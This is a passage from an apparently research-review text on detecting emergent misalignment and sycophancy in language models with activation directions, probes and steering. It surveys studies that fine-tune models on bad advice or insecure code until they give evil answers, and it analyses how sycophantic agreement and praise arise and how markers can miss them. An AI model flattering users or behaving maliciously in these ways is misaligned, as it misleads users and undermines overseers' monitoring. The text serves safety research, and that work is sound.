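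Hunter also steered models with one another's directions. On the draft's measure, the profanity and malicious-code directions were 57% to 64% effective at misaligning the published advice models, but the advice directions were only 12% to 15% effective in Hunter's own models. So a direction nearly at right angles to a model's own misalignment direction could still make it misbehave. Only ablation could show that the model's existing misbehaviour depended on that direction.

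### Bad advice and insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) challenges Soligo and colleagues more directly. Li, Dai and colleagues suspected that the directions were similar because the datasets shared a format, so they added datasets in other formats. One contained insecure code, and another taught the model unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data in a different format without changing its content. For example, they turned a question about music into a request for a function called preferred_music_style(), which returned the same sentence about recorder solos.

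| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
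| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The medical direction was closer to one learned from odd tastes in music than to one learned from the same medical advice written as code. Format therefore affected the direction more than content did in this comparison. Changing the format also reduced misaligned behaviour by an average of 52.5%.

Suppose the medical direction separates misaligned from aligned answers in the medical model by 3 standard deviations, like symptom A in the earlier worked example. If the financial and insecure-code models had equally large differences along their own directions, and the same noise, these cosines would reduce the medical marker's separation to about 2.3 in the financial model and −0.1 in the insecure-code model. A threshold with 5% false alarms would catch 75% of misaligned answers in the financial model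 but only 4% in the insecure-code model.

Li and colleagues then ran the ablation test on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Before ablation, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

Ablating a direction unrelated to medical misalignment should have had little effect. One possible explanation is that ablation sets the reading to zero, which may be far from its normal value. If ordinary answers have an average reading of 10 along some direction, ablating it shifts answers by 10 on average, which amounts to strong steering. The insecure-code direction might overlap with something that keeps the assistant well behaved, as the assistant latent seems to do in GPT-4o, where restoring it reduced misalignment. Replacing the reading with its normal average instead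 of zero would test whether the shift to zero caused the effect. The comparison also needs a random direction, which is not among the three conditions Li and colleagues report.

### Distance from the training data

As an alternative to a general misalignment direction, Li and colleagues propose that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they record the original model's activation xᵢ at the last token of each test prompt, and compare it with μ, the average activation on the training prompts:

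dᵢ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, μ).

The distance dᵢ is zero when the two point the same way. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil. The main set contains 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a small model told to be evil had answered them harmfully. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil scores averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. In the original models, the correlation averaged only −0.07.

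The correlation is strong partly because they sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and reported the best layer. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance presumably predicts a single answer much less well. Open-endedness is also a confounder for the advice datasets, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to them and leave more room for harmful advice. Open-ended prompts did not tend to lie closer to the insecure code dataset, but distance still predicted misbehaviour there.

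*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that resemblance matters. The researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), trained models on bad answers from one combination, and tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment usually spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. This suggests that moving from medical to sports advice is one of the easiest transfers, because only the subject changes.

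Distance cannot replace a marker, though. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which barely changed their meaning but could change the evil scores greatly. Distance predicted almost none of this variation. The model's own misalignment direction had a correlation of 0.69 in one case, but only 0.34 and −0.06 in the other two. A direction fitted to each model's evil scores on the 822 prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But a developer can fit such a direction only after finding prompts on which the model already misbehaves.

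### Comparison with a prompted evil persona

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same base models made evil by an instruction or by eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, they reasoned, evil scores should relate to distance from the insecure-code data in a similar way under all three methods.

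| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Given eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

The correlation for instructed models averages close to zero, but it is strongly negative in Olmo and strongly positive in Gemma. In Olmo, the instructed and fine-tuned models are practically indistinguishable on this measure. The claim of a fundamental difference therefore has good support in three of the four models, but the comparison with instructed models does not support it in Olmo.

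Even where the difference is clear, it rules out only a persona that is equally active on all prompts. An explicit instruction applies to the whole conversation, so there is no reason for its effect to weaken as prompts become less similar to a code dataset the model has never trained on. Fine-tuning could instead make an evil persona most active on prompts like those in the training data and less active on prompts that differ more from them. A marker for the persona would then be useful, provided the developer tested it on prompts that activate the persona.

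### Why the results differ

Shared advice format explains much of the pattern, including why the transfer from medical advice to sports succeeded and why the cosine changed when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code. It doesn't explain why medical advice fell outside the group formed by finance and sports in Hunter's results. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found another division that doesn't follow format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though the legal model gave at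 least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 92% of test questions.

Despite this division, a preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues found signs of a shared representation. Classifiers of harmful behaviour trained on one model's activations also performed well on the others. This seems to conflict with the near-zero cosine between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions in Olmo. But the classifiers might be detecting that an answer is harmful, which an aligned model reading the same text could also represent. To show that the models share a disposition, researchers would need activations from before the harmful answer begins.

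Low rates of misalignment are a different problem, because a difference in means computed from only a few bad answers is unreliable. Insecure code often has little effect on open-weight models. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on it and found misaligned answers in only 1.8% to 5.2% of 400 samples, or about 7 to 21 answers. The controls, trained on the same kind of code for educational purposes, gave misaligned answers slightly more often, at 4.5% to 8.0%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, and the models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the eight standard questions.

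If an insecure-code model is hardly misaligned, its direction may mostly represent something else, such as a tendency to write code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures the effect of insecure-code training by code spillover, which is code written in reply to prompts unrelated to coding. However, low misalignment rates can't fully explain the results of Li and colleagues. On their broader set of 2,000 chatbot prompts, the models trained on insecure code had an average evil score of 28 out of 100, so they probably misbehaved enough to build a direction from. Their medical model provides weaker evidence because its misalignment rate started at only 4.48% and could not fall far.

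A single rate also may not show which behaviours the ablation reduced. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18. So when a sports model's rate falls from 20.2% to 4.5%, deception could remain almost unchanged. A transfer test that reported all eight behaviours would show whether ablating the direction reduces several of them or only the villainous answers that the standard questions tend to elicit.

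The method of finding a direction matters too, because a difference in means also picks up tone and format. Suppose each activation in a toy model has three numbers, for harmful intent, reckless advice and code. If medical training produces the direction (1, 5, 0) and insecure-code training produces (1, 0, 5), their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. The two directions look unrelated even though harmful intent has risen equally in both models. A sparse autoencoder might have a latent along (1, 0, 0), which would be a good marker for both.

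This may be why the toxic persona latent worked for both code and advice in GPT-4o while differences in means disagreed in Olmo. But differences between the base models could also explain it, since GPT-4o reacts much more strongly to insecure code than most open-weight models do. Even among the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested with the same data, the average increase in misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training an autoencoder on Olmo and checking whether any latent becomes more active after both medical and insecure-code training, but not in the controls.

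On current evidence, a difference-in-means direction from one advice dataset is a reasonable marker for misalignment caused by similar advice in the same base model, but not a safe one for misalignment caused by code. A shared component might still exist, but the cosines can't show whether it does, and the ablation in Olmo is a single striking result without the controls needed to interpret it.

### Persona corruption and role miscasting

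The disagreement partly depends on what harmful fine-tuning does to a model that can play many roles. The chance of a bad answer in context c is roughly

P(bad | c) = Σᵣ P(role r | c) × P(bad | role r),

where the sum runs over the roles the model might adopt. Fine-tuning can raise this chance in two ways. In persona corruption, the roles themselves become worse, so the model's doctor, teacher and assistant all behave more harmfully than before. In role miscasting, each role behaves as it always did, but the model adopts a bad one in more contexts.

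Fine-tuning that makes a model sometimes play a villain can produce the same behavioural score as fine-tuning that corrupts the ordinary assistant. Suppose the ordinary assistant never gives bad answers and the villain gives them 80% of the time. If the model plays the villain in a quarter of conversations, 20% of its answers are bad. A corrupted assistant might also give bad answers 20% of the time.

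A marker would behave differently under miscasting and corruption. Suppose its readings average 3 when the model plays the villain and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1. Under miscasting, if the model plays the villain in a quarter of conversations, the usual threshold of 1.645 flags 27% of all conversations. On prompts that never bring out the villain, it flags only 5%, the same as for a normal model. Under corruption, the average reading might rise slightly to 0.75 in every conversation. The threshold would then flag about 19% of conversations on any set of prompts, and averaging the readings over many harmless prompts would reveal the shift.

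A marker built in advance is more likely to work under miscasting, because the bad role already exists. A developer can find the role's direction before any harmful training and use it on models misaligned by different data, as long as the data brings out the same role. If bad medical advice brings out a reckless adviser and insecure code brings out a saboteur, the developer needs a marker for each. Under corruption, one marker is enough only if different datasets push the roles in the same direction. The low cosines between the advice and code directions would therefore be a serious problem for corruption, unless the directions still share a component like the one in the toy example.

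The dependence on distance that Li and colleagues found fits miscasting, as do the insecure-code models that seemed aligned until they had to reply in Python. But a corrupted assistant could also behave worse in some contexts than in others, and fine-tuning may well cause both corruption and miscasting. A more direct test would be to prompt a misaligned model to play harmless characters, such as a teacher or a nurse. Under corruption, these characters should also become more harmful and have higher marker readings, whereas under miscasting, most of the change should occur when the model speaks as its default assistant. The prompts might suppress the bad role, so researchers would have to compare each character with the same character in the original model.

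## Sycophancy as one trait or several

Sycophancy is a hard case for a symptom-invariant marker because the word covers many behaviours, from accepting a false claim to praising a poor essay. Chen and colleagues treat them all as one trait, represented by a single persona vector. Two later studies looked for a separate direction for each behaviour and reached somewhat different conclusions.

### Agreement and praise

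Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it repeats a user's false claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement if it repeats a correct claim that 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as calling them brilliant, whether or not the claim is correct. The researchers introduced the user as a professor, who deserves no praise for simple subtraction.

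The researchers built nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple statements on subjects such as cities and Spanish words. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, so that the directions wouldn't overlap just because agreeing answers contained more praise. They kept only questions the model could reliably answer when asked neutrally. Otherwise, a model might repeat a false claim because it didn't know the right answer.

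For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference in mean activations at the last token of the answer, then combined the results from nine datasets into one main direction per layer. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The similarity between praise and either form of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same pattern.

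The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, and only later layers distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier mistook 42% of sycophantic agreements for genuine ones in the early layers, but only 7% in the late layers.

The two forms of agreement also differ in whether the repeated answer is true, so the later layers may partly separate true statements from false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. They also inserted the praise into the answers, so the praise direction may represent whether a text contains praise more than a model's inclination to give it.

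### Steering one behaviour at a time

To find out whether the model uses these directions separately, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered with each one and measured all three behaviours. They defined selectivity at each layer as

selectivity = change in target behaviour / max(1, largest change in another behaviour),

with both changes in percentage points. The minimum of 1 prevents a tiny side effect from producing an enormous ratio. They counted a layer as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and selectivity was at least 3.

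| Model | Direction | Average change in target | Average largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
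| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

Every direction had some layers where it changed its own behaviour and left the others nearly unchanged. The largest side effect came from the praise direction in Llama, which moved another behaviour by almost 8 points but changed praise about five times as much.

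The researchers also removed all the directions for one behaviour from the activations. In the later layers, they could then no longer detect that behaviour (AUC 0.44 to 0.55) but could still detect the other two. Steering also remained selective after they removed the directions for the two behaviours they weren't targeting.

The effects were much smaller on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of answers before steering. Strong steering against sycophantic agreement reduced this by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points, a selectivity of 4.5. Selectivity for genuine agreement was 2.9. In five-turn conversations from another benchmark, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model yield 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement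 direction.

The evidence on praise is weaker, because these benchmarks don't test it directly. The main experiments measured praise by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are" and classifying the adjective it chose. An agreement direction that leaves this adjective unchanged might still make the model more flattering when it comments on an essay.

### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement into two forms. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then tells the user they were right when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and adopts the user's view after the pushback. Another model wrote 3,000 openings of each kind, and the user's pushback came from the same ten phrases, such as "No, that's not right." The models under study then wrote their own replies, which GPT-5 labelled. A human annotator agreed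 with its labels on 88% of a sample of 100.

Baez and colleagues trained a probe on one form of sycophancy and tested it on the other, and did the same with steering vectors. Their method borrows from neuropsychology, where the best evidence that two abilities are distinct is that either can be impaired without the other.

| Model | Form tested | AUC, same-form probe | AUC, other-form probe | Steering range, same-form vector | Steering range, other-form vector |
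|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 points | 64 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 points | 82 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 points | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 points | 19 points |

The two forms of sycophancy share most of their representation in Gemma, consistent with the cosine of +0.84, but not in Llama. If we keep the bell-curve assumptions from the earlier worked example and reset the threshold to give 5% false alarms on opinions, the factual probe would catch about 60% of opinion sycophancy in Gemma but only 11% in Llama.

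In Llama, a probe trained on both factual and opinion sycophancy reached an AUC of 0.92 on each. A developer can therefore build one marker for two separately represented behaviours by training it on both, but the marker may not detect a third. Steering still worked better with a separate vector for each form. A combined vector could reduce Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unusable, while separate vectors reduced them to 9% and 7%.

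Gemma's shared direction may partly reflect shared wording. Its sycophantic replies often begin with a stock phrase such as "You're right to push back", whatever the subject. A classifier given only the text of the replies reached an AUC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as good as the probes. In Llama, the text classifier's AUC was up to 0.08 lower than the probe's, so the activations contained somewhat more information than the text. If a text classifier trained on Gemma's factual replies also worked on its opinion replies, shared wording would be a more likely explanation.

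The two studies agree that sycophancy needn't be a single thing inside a model, but they divide it differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise were separate in every model they tested. Baez and colleagues found that whether factual and opinion sycophancy are separate depends on the model. The two forms shared a direction in Gemma, but before the data were balanced, it gave way in 74% of factual disputes and only 26% of disputes over opinions. Mahadik and Skapars also worked with small Llama models, and their probes transferred poorly between two groups of sycophancy datasets, which may reflect the same separation between factual and opinion sycophancy.

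### Probes that read well but steer poorly

Baez and colleagues review earlier work that found sycophancy easy to detect but hard to control. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream identified these cases with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along the probe's direction barely changed how often the model gave way, from 40.7% to 41.2%.

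Steering worked better in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It reduced the sycophancy rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. A random direction in the same heads also reduced Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so some of the fall may not be specific to sycophancy. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt and the model's own apology. The residual-stream probe may therefore have been detecting signs that the model was already giving way, rather than the cause.

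A probe that depends on apologies would stop working as a marker if training removed the apologies but left the capitulation. Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy directions with truthfulness directions from earlier research. The average cosine was −0.22, and steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate without making the model less likely to abandon them. This is some evidence that sycophancy directions do more than separate true statements from false ones.

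### When one form falls and another rises

Suppose a developer builds a marker from agreement with false claims, and its average reading is 3 in conversations that show this behaviour and 0 in normal ones. The direction for unearned praise has a cosine of 0.2 with the marker, the upper limit that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. If both behaviours are equally strong along their own directions, unearned praise raises the reading by 0.6. The old model agrees with false claims in 40% of test conversations and gives unearned praise in 15%. After new training, agreement with false claims falls to 10% and unearned praise rises to 32%.

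Old model: 0.40 × 3 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 1.29

New model: 0.10 × 3 + 0.32 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49

The marker falls by more than 60% while unearned praise more than doubles. This is a failure of equal slopes across symptoms.

The two rates of praise are realistic. *Sycophantic Praise*, a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, estimated that GPT-5.4 gave excessive praise in 15.1% of responses and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. A developer who tested only factual questions could miss the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of those about chemistry. So a second marker, built from praise, would also need test conversations where the model is inclined to praise the user.

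A similar split has occurred in real training, though between other forms of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. Pretraining is followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), then by preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. Some models go through a further stage before release. The researchers measured how often models dropped correct answers under pressure, how often they adopted a user's opinion, and how often they showed social sycophancy, such as validating the user or avoiding direct advice.

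| Form | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Dropping correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Dropping correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Adopting opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Adopting opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
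| Adopting opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Between SFT and release, Tülu 3 became 5.2 points less likely to drop a correct answer but 8.7 points more likely to adopt the user's opinion. SFT itself made all three models less likely to drop a correct answer and increased the other two behaviours. The comparison with base models is less reliable, because they aren't trained to hold conversations and may change their answers for that reason alone.

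### A common source in the model

Separate directions could have a common source earlier in the model. For example, the model might form a representation from the user's message that the user wants approval, and separate mechanisms for praise and agreement might both depend on it. Readings taken at the end of the answer could miss that representation. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in early layers, which suggests that the two share an early stage, but the direction for praise was already separate in those layers.

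A cosine of 0.2 is also compatible with some overlap between the directions for agreement and praise. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all three parts at right angles. The cosine then equals the squared length of the shared part, so that length is √0.2, or about 0.45. A marker along the shared part would have 45% of the separation of a marker built for either behaviour. If the marker built for one behaviour had a separation of 3 standard deviations, the shared marker would catch about 38% of cases with 5% false alarms. The small side effects of steering suggest that any shared part has little influence on behaviour, at least where the researchers steered.

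Steering with a single sycophancy vector can work even if sycophancy is several traits. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a difference in means computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so adding it can increase several independent behaviours at once. A better test would remove the separate agreement and praise directions from the general vector and steer with the remainder. If this still changed both behaviours, and ablating the remainder reduced both, they would have a common cause in the model. Neither study of separate directions reports this test.

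### A common source in training

The usual candidate for a common source in training is reward for user approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If a share p of answers agreed with a false claim before training, the change in that share is

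change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, and Z = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀. With p = 0.3, m₁ = 2 and m₀ = 1, the share rises by 0.21/1.3, or about 16 points, to 46%. If the model never agreed with the claim to begin with, p is zero and the share doesn't change.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public preference models reward agreement. For each of many questions that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The preference models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

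The same formula applies to praise if m₁ and m₀ are answers with and without it. A reward that favours both praise and agreement will therefore increase both, as in the label account of sycophancy. But this shared reward wouldn't by itself create anything for a marker to detect.

It's also unclear how much sycophancy comes from approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

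In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points at the same stage, using different questions and challenges. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes such disagreements partly to the measure, since a model may change its answer more often either because the user influences it more or because it was less sure of the answer.

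Blank and colleagues traced sycophancy to the models that wrote the training answers rather than to human approval. Much of the training data paired a preferred answer from a large model with a rejected answer from a small one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. However, the researchers found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement in the data. A model might pick up a habit of praise from its teacher in the same way, but they measured only agreement.

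The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose could provide a more direct test. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. Researchers could train one copy of a model with the penalty and one without, keep the amount of praise equal in the agreeing and correcting answers, and then measure unearned praise in both copies. If the penalty also reduced praise, agreement and praise would probably share a cause inside the model. In the closest existing result, Wei and colleagues found that training on data about opinions also stopped the larger PaLM models from accepting false sums, but both behaviours are forms of agreement. None of the studies discussed here includes the corresponding test for praise.

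## Carrying a direction to later training stages and other models

Developers want to reuse a marker on models created after the marker was built. How hard this is depends on how the old and new models are related. The new model may be a later stage of the same training run, as when a pretrained model becomes an assistant. It may be a separate fine-tune of the same pretrained weights. Or it may come from a separate pretraining run, as models from different developers do and models of different sizes within one family usually do.

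### Shared and separate coordinates

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each axis of the residual stream, so it keeps its meaning only if the axes still represent the same things. Further training changes the weights in small steps, and every layer already reads and writes along the existing axes. Moving a concept to other axes would require many layers to change together without improving accuracy, so what the axes represent mostly stays the same. For the same reason, the axes represent mostly the same things in two copies fine-tuned from the same weights.

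A separately pretrained model starts from random weights, and nothing determines which axes it will use to represent what. If we rotate the activations of the toy model from the introduction by a right angle, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and adjust the weights to match, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. The average flattering activation moves from (5, 2) to (−2, 5), and the average plain one from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Both now give a reading of −1/√10, or about −0.3, along the old flattery direction (3, 1), so the marker no longer separates flattering answers from plain ones, although the model flatters as much as before.

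Separately pretrained models may have activations with different numbers of dimensions. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, activations have 3,584 dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so a direction from one can't be applied to the other without some way of mapping between them.

### From pretraining to the finished assistant

The developers of OLMo-3-7B published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 of them. A model in pretraining doesn't follow system prompts, so they adapted the usual procedure: they described a character called Alex who intends harm, and asked what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. They then steered later versions of the model with

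h ← h + cμ · v/|v|,

where μ is the average length of the activations in the model they were steering. Activations change in size during pretraining, and this scaling lets the same coefficient c mean a push of the same relative strength at every checkpoint.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the procedure to work, so the representations may have formed earlier. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

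Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, though those from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. Post-training therefore seems to reuse directions formed during pretraining. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining. This is far above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, but it means the direction still changed substantially during pretraining.

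A cosine of 0.3 is a bigger problem for detection than for steering. Someone who steers with a poorly aligned vector can add more of it, at least until the answers become incoherent. Scaling up a marker's readings doesn't improve detection, because it scales up their noise equally. Suppose the final vector separated evil answers from normal ones by 3 standard deviations, with equal noise in all directions. The early vector would separate them by only 0.9, and at a 5% false alarm rate it would catch 23% of the evil answers, compared with 91% for the final vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested their vectors by steering, so their result shows that a direction persists through training, but not that an early vector would still work as a marker.

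OLMo's post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, but it became harder to steer towards evil or sycophancy only with direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning made little further difference.

A model's resistance to steering is a poor measure of how strong its disposition is. Blank and colleagues tested the same model's behaviour and found that it abandoned correct answers much more often after preference training than before, which suggests that the training did not weaken its sycophancy. This result and the steering result can both be right. Moskvoretskii and colleagues subtract the unsteered score from the steered one, so a model that is already more sycophantic has less room to rise. They also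 score a broader trait than the abandonment of correct answers.

The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. They found vectors at its earliest published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and those for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly worked well on the finished assistant. But vectors for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. So even within one training run, how well a direction persists depends on the trait and the model, and a developer would have to check each time.

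### Different facets of one trait

The vectors may also represent different things at different checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues labelled the evil answers used to build each vector with four motives from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, idealism, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in OLMo's pretraining. A shrinking share of the sycophantic answers avoided confronting a problematic view. The overall mixture stayed fairly stable, but the "evil" vectors at different checkpoints were built from answers with somewhat different motives.

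The way researchers elicit a trait also matters. The team built evil vectors from three kinds of text: descriptions of what Alex would do, dialogues in which Alex speaks, and stories about Alex. They then steered the model with each vector and tested it on all three kinds of text.

| Vector built from | Increase on descriptions | Increase on dialogues | Increase on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
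| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The figures are increases in an evil score from 0 to 100, which averaged less than 2 without steering. Every vector raised the score on every format, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories could be chance. A vector didn't always work best on its own format. The story vector had the largest effect on dialogues. This transfer across formats is encouraging for a symptom-invariant marker. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that each method brings out distinct facets of the trait. A developer who changes the elicitation method between two models, as this team had to do for a model that couldn't follow instructions, may therefore measure slightly different things in each.

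### Transplanting a direction between relatives

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether a misalignment direction from one model would work in another that shared only its pretraining. They mainly used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which they fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA. This method takes little compute because it trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter's rank is the number of directions along which it can change a layer's output. They then took the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers from the fine-tuned models.

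Adding this direction to the other model made an average of 2.83% of its answers misaligned across three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. With 800 answers per condition, that is roughly 23 misaligned answers against 9. In a larger test of one run, the rate was 3.55%, compared with 0.38% for a direction representing sentiment and 0.55% without steering. The effect was small but appeared on all eight test questions. A general disturbance to the model is an unlikely explanation, because adding the sentiment direction did not raise the rate.

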